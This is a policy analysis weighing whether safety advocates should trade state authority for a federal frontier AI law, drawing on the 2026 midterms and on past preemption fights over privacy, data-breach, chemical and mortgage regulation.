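The only enacted law on Steptoe's list is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. The House passed it 409 to 2. So Congress can legislate on AI when the victims are easy to picture and almost nobody wants to defend the conduct. Support from several large platforms also helped the bill pass.

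The DEFIANCE Act, from Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. This would be an obvious addition to the first law, which relies on prosecutors and regulators. The Senate passed a version in 2024 and passed the bill again in January 2026, but in early August it still hadn't become law, even though the first law had passed almost unanimously.

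National security is the other subject on which Congress can move quickly. In 2024 it took less than two months to pass a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban in the United States. Frontier AI bills are also partly about national security, so the TikTok law gives some reason to hope that Congress would pass a second AI law. It gives less reason to expect enforcement, since Trump put off applying it for about a year.

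Congress showed plenty of interest in AI before the midterms. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June the House passed a package on children's online safety that included rules for chatbots. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

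But the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted coming out of committee that summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September, partly because neither party had a settled position. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

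### Gridlock blocked preemption too

Supporters of preemption faced the same Congress, and their prospects had improved little since the two defeats of 2025. When the White House sent Congress its framework in March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that a lack of consensus could doom it.

Gridlock in Congress makes refusing the trade less risky. One argument for accepting a mediocre deal is that a worse one may follow, with preemption and no federal duties, but a gridlocked Congress would struggle to pass that too. Urging acceptance for fear of a worse law assumes that Congress can act, so an advocate who rejected GAAIA because Congress is too slow to improve laws should not have been very afraid that it would suddenly strip the states of their powers.

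Gridlock helps whichever side already has the law it wants. It leaves states free to legislate while there is no federal statute, but once a ceiling is in force, it keeps that ceiling in place until the sunset. A person can therefore consistently think that Congress probably won't pass the trade and that the trade would be hard to correct if it passed.

The past record may be a poor guide here, because any Congress that enacted the trade would have just shown that it could pass a law on frontier AI, with sponsors from both parties and staff who understood the subject. An improvement to that law should therefore have a better chance of passing than the average AI bill. But preemption would have helped win votes for the first law, and the second bill could not offer it again. The slow progress of the DEFIANCE Act also suggests that passing a first law doesn't make it much easier to pass a second.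 A q of 0.3 still looks reasonable on this evidence, though it is a guess.

### Bullock's fear of a framework stuck in 2026

Bullock feared lock-in even though he thought GAAIA was the best federal framework yet introduced. He saw the laws in California, New York and Illinois as foundations that states would build on. He also expected that as the risks became harder to deny, legislatures would pass laws that had been politically unrealistic in 2026, unless Congress had barred them.

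He explained why in his 2025 essay. Nobody can know in advance which problems a new technology will cause, so it is impossible to draw the final line between state and federal authority early on. Legislators have to try things, see what happens and adjust. He thought even a three-year ban might be too long for AI, because three years earlier OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. He suggested that two years might be short enough if the ban covered only narrow, well-defined kinds of law.

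GAAIA's preemption clause would have expired after three years, so the framework could last "indefinitely", as Bullock said it might, only if Congress renewed preemption without improving the rest of the law. Congress could attach a renewal to a must-pass bill, as Scalise wanted to do with preemption in 2025, and companies could cite their three years of practice under the federal rules. But Congress would still have to vote for the renewal, and opponents could ask for stronger duties in return. The danger is greatest in the first three years, when the law's critics would have the least to bargain with.

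Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a July 2026 reply to Bullock, argues that GAAIA would have taken much less from the states than he claimed. The missing word is "model". The draft barred state laws on developing AI models, which only a few companies do at the frontier. It did not bar state laws on developing the far more numerous products built with those models, and it expressly protected state laws on what happens after a model is deployed. On this reading, a state could have kept writing new rules for chatbots, hiring tools and automated decisions throughout the three years.

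This is a good answer for someone worried about children or job applicants, but a much weaker one for someone worried about catastrophic risk. The laws that person wants states to pass next, such as stricter testing before release or stronger protection for model weights, would regulate how companies develop frontier models, so even the narrowest reading of the clause covers them.

### Leicht's case for dealing before the midterms

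Leicht accepted that Congress was unpredictable and that a deal might fail, but he still wanted safety advocates to seek one before November 2026 because he expected their position to get worse. A week after Ball published his proposal, Leicht wrote that people tended to confuse a narrow contest with a wider one. Safety advocates were gaining on the people who wanted faster AI development, but both camps were about to lose control of the subject to groups and politicians with larger followings.

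Leicht reasoned that voters notice AI through their jobs and their children, so as voters grow more worried, politicians will offer them laws about those. Labour unions and child safety groups had willingly helped kill a moratorium that threatened the laws each group favoured, but he thought they would have much less reason to spend effort on a clause about safety plans for frontier models. He saw "no obvious mechanisms" that would make frontier safety a popular cause, and thought that neither movement-building nor warning shots would be enough.

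He did not think a Democratic win would save the cause. A partisan bill was unlikely to pass the Senate, and the next Congress would not sit until 3 January 2027, which he considered a long wait given how often new generations of AI models appear. He predicted that after the midterms politics would be trickier and "the windows for frontier policy smaller".

He wanted a deal that would trade fairly broad preemption for narrow but strong frontier safety rules. He thought Ball's transparency duties were too little, and that safety advocates would need something like light testing before release.

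### What followed

Mythos was a warning shot in April 2026, and it had more effect than Leicht had expected. It led Trahan to negotiate over preemption and moved the White House towards testing. In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the Democrats could end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives.

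The super PAC threat also looked weaker than Leicht had feared. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while PACs that favour AI safety did well. Hashim concluded that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money.

The offers on frontier safety improved. Trahan wrote on 1 December that the FRONTIER Act's requirements had once felt like the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress but were now "table stakes", and her November revisions would strengthen them. The rival outline for a SAFE AI Act, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, had three sponsors, including a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. In a letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader to have a plan for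 AI regulation ready on the first day.

So the opening for frontier policy had grown by early December 2026, contrary to Leicht's prediction. An advocate who turned down Ball's terms in 2025 and GAAIA's in June 2026 could by then choose between bills that required more of developers. The FRONTIER Act also took less authority from the states than GAAIA would have.

His larger argument has held up better. Data centres were the most visible AI issue in the election. According to Trahan, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on them and chose limits in all but one. Hickok and Rotenberg noted that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Hashim, however, doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races. None of this shows much public demand for incident reports or safety plans.

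The Democrats' plans are also expanding to other subjects, as Leicht expected. Van Hollen's covers energy costs, export controls, the AI industry's financing and developers' liability. Trahan wants Congress to deal with jobs and harm done by AI agents. A large bill could attract more votes for frontier safety, or it could make frontier safety one of many items that negotiators could drop.

No one has yet turned the better offers into law either. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalled that years of anger at social media companies after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress. Waiting also had a downside, because developers released several generations of models in the meantime without any federal transparency duties. Still, it is hard to say that advocates missed a chance,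 since the old Congress never brought a frontier bill to the floor of either chamber.

### What the new Congress can do with Trump in office

If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, it will expire with the old Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The table assumes that Democrats end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, they all vote together, and every member of Congress votes.

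| Action | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 senators |
| Reject a nominee in the Senate | 51 | None |
| Override a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and 29 representatives |

Winning over four Republican senators is realistic. Hawley has already worked with Blumenthal, and Hashim expects defeat to make other Republicans more willing to defy Trump. Winning over the 11 senators and 29 representatives needed to override a veto would be much harder. In practice, a frontier law can pass before January 2029 only if Trump accepts it.

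People disagree about whether Trump would sign a stronger law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto leaves room only for light regulation, which Londono would welcome. Hashim thinks Trump could sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, because Trump hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. Hashim expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, including compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in early 2027. But Trump settled for voluntary promises in the September Accord, which is a reason to doubt that he would sign anything so strict.

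Trump has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard, which gives Democrats something to bargain with. In return for signing a bill, he will probably insist that it preempt state law. Democrats could refuse and pass a bill that leaves state law alone, but he would have little reason to sign it. If they agree to preemption, they will have nothing comparable to offer him for a second bill.

Congress can do some useful things without a new AI law. Committees can subpoena the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish and question officials who neglect their duties, although the administration can fight subpoenas in court. Democrats can demand more money for CAISI in the spending bills Trump needs to keep the government open. But his administration has withheld money that Congress appropriated for other purposes, so CAISI might not receive everything it was promised. The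 Senate can reject a weak nominee for the Under Secretary's job that the FRONTIER Act would create, but it cannot make Trump nominate a better one, and the office would not enforce the law while the job was vacant.

The election therefore improves the prospects of the first law more than those of a second. If Trump signed a bill early in 2027 with GAAIA's three-year preemption term, preemption would end early in 2030. For most of that time, any amendment to strengthen the law would need either his signature or those 40 Republican votes. A new president would have about a year to work with Congress before the states got their authority back.

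## What do the stalled privacy and data-breach bills show?

In 2005, members of Congress began trying to replace state laws on data breaches and consumer privacy with national standards. By late 2026, Congress had passed no general law on either subject. Opponents of the trade can cite this record when they say, as Brad Carson did, that Congress has stalled on technology for two decades. But the states kept their powers throughout, so the record is better evidence of whether Congress would strengthen a law than of whether officials would enforce one.

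### How breach notification spread

A breach notification law requires organisations that lose control of personal data to tell the people affected. California passed the first one in 2002, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter opposing that federal bill. That spring, intruders had broken into a state payroll database covering about 265,000 public employees, who heard nothing for weeks.

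Like a frontier transparency law, the law made companies disclose their failures and relied on lawyers, customers and embarrassment to push them to improve. It did not prescribe safeguards, but it let customers sue if a violation injured them.

In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their records. Only California required such a notice. After attorneys general in other states protested, the company notified about 110,000 more people. More than twenty other states passed breach laws that year, and by the end of 2009 the total was 45. In March 2018, Alabama became the fiftieth state to pass one.

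Congress began work in the same year as the ChoicePoint scandal. These were the main bills:

- The Data Accountability and Trust Act (H.R. 4127), from Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican. It would have overridden state laws on breach notices and data security. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in March 2006, but the House never voted on it. A revised version passed the House in December 2009 and died in the Senate.
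- The Financial Data Protection Act (H.R. 3997), which the House Financial Services Committee approved in 2006. It would also have overridden state laws that let people freeze their credit files, and offered a federal freeze only to victims of identity theft.
- The Personal Data Privacy and Security Act, from Senators Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in four successive Congresses. The 2009 version had support from both parties but never got a vote, according to an encyclopedia article, *American Privacy Rights Act*.
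- The Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015 (H.R. 1770), from Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, who was then in the House. Ten years before she helped to sink the AI moratorium, Blackburn wanted a national standard that preempted state law.

The main bills generally relied on federal agencies and state attorneys general to sue companies. They did not let people sue the companies that had lost their data.

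### Why the breach bills failed

Legislators disagreed about when a company should have to tell people about a data breach. California required notice whenever an unauthorised person acquired unencrypted personal data. Under Stearns's first draft, a company had to give notice only if it saw a "significant risk of identity theft". Business groups argued, reasonably, that people would ignore warnings if they received too many. But the company would judge the risk itself, and it had an incentive to find the risk small. The rule would have done no harm in California as a federal minimum, but if it had overridden state law, companies could have stopped sending notices that Californians were already getting.

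In July 2015, 47 state attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt their states' data-breach laws, arguing that states could respond to new threats faster. After hackers took data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, two House members drafted another bill to preempt state laws, and 32 attorneys general opposed it.

Blackburn and Welch had proposed a compromise that would give companies one national rule and let the FTC fine them for weak data security. Democrats objected that the bill covered fewer kinds of data than many state laws did. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 20 along party lines, and Welch voted against his own bill.

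Some of the obstacles had little to do with the states. In 2006 three House committees each approved a different breach bill, and Republican leaders never chose which one to bring to the floor. By 2015 banks and retailers were fighting over security rules. Banks already had federal rules and wanted similar ones for retailers, because thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from Target in 2013. Retailers replied that rules written for banks did not suit them.

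Meanwhile, the commercial case for a federal law weakened. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) suggest in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that the best time for preemption is after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. Congress missed that moment on data breaches. Once nearly every state had a law, large companies learned to write notices that satisfied the strictest ones, so a national rule would have saved them less.

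Congress did act on health data. In 2009 it required hospitals and insurers to report breaches, and it left stricter state laws in place.

### The privacy bill that came closest

A comprehensive privacy law sets rules for how companies across industries collect, use and sell personal data. California passed the first state version in 2018, and Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia had followed by mid-2022.

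The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 was openly a trade, much like the later proposals on AI. States would give up most of their privacy laws, and in return people nationwide would get strong protections and a limited right to sue. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy*, calls this a "grand bargain" and sees little chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing without one. Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, led the bill in the House.

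The preemption clause would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions" of the federal act, but it exempted sixteen categories of law, including breach notification and general consumer protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). It also exempted some laws by name, such as the Illinois statute on biometric data.

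The FTC, state attorneys general and state privacy authorities could all have enforced the act. Starting two years after enactment, injured people could have sued for damages in federal court after notifying the FTC or their state's attorney general.

On 20 July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. Both members who voted no, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats. Eshoo had proposed letting states pass stronger protections than the bill's.

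The California Privacy Protection Agency then wrote to House leaders to oppose the bill. It argued in *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) that Congress was offering a "false choice" between national rights and strong state ones. Californians had voted in 2020 to let their legislature amend the state's privacy law only to further its purpose, so legislators could strengthen the law but not weaken it. The federal bill would have removed that guarantee. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the 2020 vote, called the bill a "Trojan horse" in a letter also titled *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022).

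The claim that the federal bill would leave Californians with weaker protection was doubtful. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites three advocacy groups' comparison of 25 features of the bill and California's law. The groups judged the bill stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal. At least two of the groups had welcomed the bill, so their scoring may have been generous. But the bill did include limits on data collection and protections against discrimination that California's law lacked.

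California had a better argument about adapting to future changes. Brookings conceded that the state law might adapt more easily, because California's agency could write new rules on many subjects, while the federal bill allowed rules only on specific ones. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, made this point when she said states must be able to "address rapid changes in technology". She declined to bring the bill to the floor, and it expired with that Congress.

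This dispute was much more about drift than enforcement. The bill would even have let California's agency enforce the federal law the same way it enforces the state's, although the agency doubted that this would work smoothly. Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar, considered the federal bill stronger than California's law, according to Brookings, yet defended Pelosi in *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*. Those positions are consistent because, in the earlier arithmetic, a federal law can be better than the existing state laws and still not be worth losing the later state laws that a ceiling would prevent.

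Besides Pelosi, the bill faced an obstacle in Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who led the Senate Commerce Committee. She complained of "major enforcement holes" and never supported the bill, so it might have died in the Senate even if the House had passed it.

### The cancelled session of 2024

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which borrowed heavily from the earlier bill (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It too would have overridden most comprehensive state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions. It would have let the FTC and a wider range of state officials enforce the law, and let individuals sue in some cases.

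A House subcommittee approved the bill on 23 May, and the full committee scheduled a session for 27 June. Some Republicans disliked a section banning discrimination in the use of personal data, so McMorris Rodgers removed it. Many civil rights groups and Democrats then withdrew their support. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed letting individuals sue. Kerry reports that House Republican leaders made it known they would not bring the bill to a vote. The committee cancelled its session shortly before it was due to start.

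Preemption played a smaller part in APRA's failure than in 2022. The bill failed mainly because each concession to one party lost it votes in the other, and because its sponsors lacked the support of the people who controlled the House floor.

### A weaker offer in 2026

In February 2025 House Republicans set up a working group without Democrats, and on 22 April 2026 John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413). It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. But it would also let a company collect whatever data was reasonably necessary for the purposes disclosed in its privacy notice. The two earlier bills tied collection mostly to the service the customer had asked for.

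Preemption would go much further. The bill overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026), which is broader than "covered by". According to Brookings, the Supreme Court has read "covering" language to displace a state law only where federal law substantially takes over its subject. The Court has called "related to" language "deliberately expansive". Officials from 17 states and California's privacy agency warned that the clause might reach breach notification laws, which ADPPA had expressly protected (state attorneys general, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act*, 2026).

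Only the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. The attorneys general complained that they could not seek civil penalties and that a company would get 45 days to fix any violation before facing action. They also predicted that preemption would leave privacy law "frozen in time" until Congress amended it.

Opt-out signals are browser settings that tell every website not to sell a person's data, and twelve states require businesses to obey them. The SECURE Data Act would have the Secretary of Commerce study these signals for three years, but it provides no way to put the results into effect. Congress would have to pass another law to restore a protection that people in those twelve states already had.

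Supporters see the bill as a summary of what the states have already agreed on. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, praises it for keeping costs down and giving all Americans the same protection. At the House hearing on 3 June, a software industry witness said that 21 of the 22 state privacy laws shared a core structure, but that states had since added about 30 amendments (LaCasse, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*). No Democrat on the subcommittee backed the bill, and it had no companion bill in the Senate.

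By October 2026 Congress had enacted two of the 49 privacy proposals tracked by a professional association, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. They were the Take It Down Act and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which limits the sale of information about mortgage applicants. No comprehensive bill had passed. The SECURE Data Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first, and the new Democratic House is unlikely to revive it unchanged. Pallone said at the hearing that he still hoped for a compromise based on the two earlier bills.

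| Bill | Furthest stage | State laws it would have displaced | Who could have sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Accountability and Trust Act (2005, revised 2009) | Passed the House in 2009 | Breach notification and data security laws | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Data Security and Breach Notification Act (2015) | House committee | Breach notification and data security laws | FTC and state attorneys general |
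| ADPPA (2022) | House committee | Laws "covered by" the bill, except sixteen categories | FTC, state attorneys general and privacy authorities; individuals after two years |
| APRA (2024) | House subcommittee | Most comprehensive privacy laws, with listed exceptions | FTC and state officials; individuals in some cases |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Subcommittee hearing | Any law that "relates to" the bill | FTC and state attorneys general |

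### What bills that never passed can prove

Because the privacy and data-breach bills never passed, neither history includes a case in which Congress took power from the states and then neglected the subject. Evidence of that has to come from fields where a preemption law did pass.

The failed bills provide no direct evidence of p, the chance of federal enforcement, because officials had no new law to enforce. The nearest evidence is the FTC's record under its existing powers, which is mildly encouraging. The agency made ChoicePoint pay $10 million in civil penalties in 2006 and had settled 50 data security cases by January 2014. But the commission has changed since then, and the digital rights group EFF, objecting to the SECURE Data Act, says the current administration has "gutted" federal consumer enforcement agencies.

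The histories of these bills are more relevant to q, the chance that Congress strengthens a weak law. Twenty-one years without a general breach law is weaker evidence than it seems that Congress can't update its rules for technology, because many of the bills stalled over whether to preempt state law at all. A later amendment would be easier to pass in that it would not have to reopen that argument, but harder in that Congress could not offer companies preemption a second time. Because these differences have opposite effects, the record gives little reason to move far from the 0.3 used earlier.

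The stalled bills are much better evidence about what states do when Congress leaves them alone. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when ADPPA cleared committee, and 22 had them four years later. In 2023 California passed the Delete Act, which required the state to build a tool that lets people tell every registered data broker at once to erase their records. The tool opened in January 2026, and more than 280,000 people had used it by late April. ADPPA would probably have preempted the Delete Act. But it would also have required the FTC to create a similar "Do Not Collect" system for data brokers, and nobody can know how well that would have worked.

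The chance of later state laws (r) looks higher than the 0.5 assumed in the worked example, at least for privacy and data breaches. This should be more useful to a critic of the trade than the complaint about gridlock.

Privacy advocates also have some reason to take Leicht's warning seriously. They had a strong bill within reach in 2022, but by 2026 the main bill on offer was, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, worse than no federal privacy law. The offer got worse because Republicans had won control of Congress and stopped negotiating with Democrats, so it is weak evidence that waiting itself leads to worse offers. The weaker bill hasn't passed either, and advocates have gained 17 state laws in the meantime.

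The terms of a federal law mattered more to EPIC and to Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, than any general distrust of Washington. EPIC had welcomed ADPPA, which would have preempted some state laws, but in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* it objected to weak rules combined with broad preemption. Kerry found that Weiser would have accepted a preemptive law at least as strong as Colorado's.

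### If a weak breach law had passed in 2005

Suppose that at the end of 2005 Congress had passed a law like Stearns's first draft, and that it barred stricter state laws and had no expiry date. Companies would have had to notify people only when they saw a significant risk of identity theft. The law would have covered only names combined with Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers or bank details. Suppose also that Congress, which alone could have added to that list, never did.

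The federal law would have immediately helped people in states without breach laws. Alabama residents, for example, would have had a right to some notices about twelve years earlier than they did. But 45 states had their own laws by the end of 2009, so for most of the country the federal law would have been an improvement for four years at most. People in many states would have lost some protection from the first day because their state laws were stricter.

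The losses would have grown as the states' real improvements failed to happen:

| Year | What states actually did | What the imagined ceiling would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | California added medical and health insurance information | Blocked it, though the 2009 federal health law would have filled much of the gap |
| 2013 | California added email addresses and usernames with passwords | Blocked it |
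| 2014 | Florida gave companies 30 days to notify people | Blocked it |
| 2015 | Connecticut made companies offer a year of identity theft protection after some breaches | Probably blocked it |
| 2018 | California let people sue for fixed damages when poor security led to a breach | Probably blocked it |

Few legislators in 2005 would have considered an email password sensitive, but by 2013 a thief could often use one to get into a person's bank, shopping and social media accounts. Under the hypothetical law, a company that lost millions of passwords would not have had to tell anyone.

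The assumption that Congress would never have amended the law may be too pessimistic. The Equifax breach led Congress to make credit freezes free nationwide in 2018, and if a federal breach law had been in force, members might have improved it in the same bill. Even so, the public would have waited more than a decade. A three-year sunset like GAAIA's would have made a much bigger difference, because the ceiling would have lapsed at the end of 2008, before four of the five improvements in the table, unless Congress renewed it.

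### The people whom refusal left out

Supporters of the federal bills make a serious argument that refusing them also harmed people. In June 2026, 28 states still had no comprehensive privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said at the House hearing that whether Americans' data was protected depended "entirely on which state they're in", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

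This reply is strongest against the decision to block ADPPA. If it had become law at the end of 2022, it would have limited data collection and protected people against discrimination in every state, and people could have sued under it from the end of 2024. Daniel Castro made this case in ITIF's *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections* (2022), conceding that the bill was "far from perfect" but calling it an important compromise. Forty-eight public interest groups correctly warned Pelosi that a failure to act might hold back progress for years.

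Blocking the bill also unfairly hurt people in states with no privacy law. They went without protection because California's leaders wanted to protect a law that their own residents would keep. An advocate in California or New York who turned down a federal AI law would do much the same to people in other states, if the benefits of a state's frontier law stopped at its borders.

Refusing a federal frontier AI law leaves other states with a smaller gap in protection than refusing a federal privacy law did. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, people in Alabama can read it too, and any precaution the company takes with a model protects users everywhere. But a Californian's right to delete her data does nothing for someone in Alabama. A gap remains for confidential incident reports, which go to officials in the states that require them, and for emergency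 powers over a dangerous model, which no state could use on behalf of the whole country.

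## What happened where Congress did override state law?

Some preemption laws have been in force for decades, so we can check whether federal officials did the work they had taken over from the states. In mortgage lending they mostly didn't, and the states regained some of their power only after a financial crisis. But federal car safety standards have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The best-known federal failure, on toxic chemicals, is a weaker example of preemption than it looks, because the states were still largely free to act while Washington did little.

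### Forty years of neglect on chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of industrial chemicals. Companies had to submit new chemicals for review, but tens of thousands already on sale could stay on the market untested. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only if it found an "unreasonable risk", and it had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would work. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that by 2009 the EPA's inventory listed about 82,000 chemicals and the agency had restricted five.

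The EPA had chosen asbestos, a known cause of cancer, as its test case. It gave notice in 1979 that it was considering rules, and banned nearly all uses in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down the ban, mainly because the agency had not properly weighed the ban's benefits against its costs. For the next 25 years the EPA did not try to ban another chemical already on the market.

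Reformers blamed the law's cost test, but *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), which draws on the EPA's internal records, largely blames how the executive branch handled the law. It reports that White House budget officials held up the rule after the asbestos industry lobbied them. EPA officials who disliked cost-benefit analysis then refused to put a money value on the lives the ban would save, although standard methods would have shown that the ban was worth the cost. If this is right, better drafting alone would not have saved the ban.

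Preemption under TSCA applied to one chemical at a time, and only after the EPA had acted on it. Even then, a state could usually ban the chemical outright. The EPA acted so rarely that it displaced few state rules in these years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.

By the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. These laws often affected products sold in other states, because manufacturers preferred to change a product everywhere rather than make a special version for one state. After Maine banned the plastics chemical BPA from some children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all of its children's products.

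TSCA shows that a federal agency can neglect a law for decades, but also that preemption does less harm when it takes effect only after the agency acts, a safeguard the AI bills lack.

### The chemical bargain of 2016

The spread of state laws eventually made the chemical industry want a national standard. Disputes over preemption had doomed earlier attempts at reform (K&L Gates, *The Most Contentious Issue*, 2016). But in 2016 Congress passed an overhaul, the Lautenberg Act, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and by voice vote in the Senate (Squire Patton Boggs, 2016).

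Democrats got binding deadlines for the EPA and a risk test that ignored cost, and in return they accepted broader preemption. Under the old law, only a federal restriction could displace a state's. Now states also can't restrict a particular use of a chemical if the EPA finds that use poses no unreasonable risk.

States with strong chemical programmes won some protection in the Lautenberg Act, which preserved restrictions they had adopted before 22 April 2016. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) explained that preemption under the Act covers only the uses and risks that the EPA considered, and never reaches state rules on reporting, monitoring or disclosure. Frontier AI transparency laws consist mostly of such rules, so a preemption clause copied from the Act would leave much of them in force.

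The law also generally bars states from adding new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA is reviewing it. This pause starts once the agency has settled the scope of its review, and it ends if the agency misses its deadline for finishing.

The EPA soon began missing deadlines routinely. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency settled the scope of its first ten reviews on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines for those chemicals. It typically finished fewer than a tenth of its new-chemical reviews within the required 90 days. Officials mainly blamed a lack of staff. In 2024 they wrote a plan to improve hiring, but they paused it after a reorganisation in October 2025.

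The EPA's funding for this work was also uncertain. Industry fees cover part of it, but in September 2026 Congress extended the agency's power to charge them only until 11 December. Members had considered amending TSCA but put it off as the midterms approached, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).

Rothschild thinks Democrats struck the wrong bargain. She argues that during Trump's first term the EPA left out some of the ways people are exposed to chemicals, which made it easier to find no unreasonable risk. Such a finding could leave people without state or federal protection. Still, the same EPA found in 2020 that methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined.

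Enforcing the overhauled law has been difficult even for willing officials. Biden's EPA restricted methylene chloride in 2024, but an appeals court threw out the rule in September 2026 for legal errors and insufficient evidence (Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The EPA has had more success with asbestos. In March 2024 it banned several uses of the most common type, 33 years after it lost the first case. Trump's EPA defended the new ban in court (Borst (2026), in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). On 19 November 2026 the judges dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown a right to sue (Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

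The states have kept a good deal of power. Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group that thinks Congress took too much power from the states, concludes in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) that they can still lead on many, if not most, chemicals.

### A lender's regulator takes over

Mortgage lending is a much stronger case for the critics. By early 2004 more than 30 states had laws against predatory lending (loans made on abusive terms or to people who can't repay them). On 7 January, without a vote in Congress, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises nationally chartered banks, exempted those banks from state laws that restricted their lending.

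In exchange, the OCC offered a federal standard that barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they would get by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay (OCC (2004)). The OCC described this as a precaution, because it saw "scant evidence" of predatory practices at national banks (OCC's *Combating Abusive Lending*). It also claimed the exclusive right to supervise national banks, which made it hard for state officials to step in.

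The OCC rarely used that right publicly. Arthur Wilmarth, a professor of banking law, told Congress in 2007 that since 1995 the OCC had not issued a single public enforcement order against any of the eight largest national banks for breaking consumer lending laws. The OCC said its examiners fixed problems privately, but outsiders could not check this. It also had a financial incentive to be lenient, because it lived on fees from national banks, and a bank that disliked its regulator could switch to a state charter.

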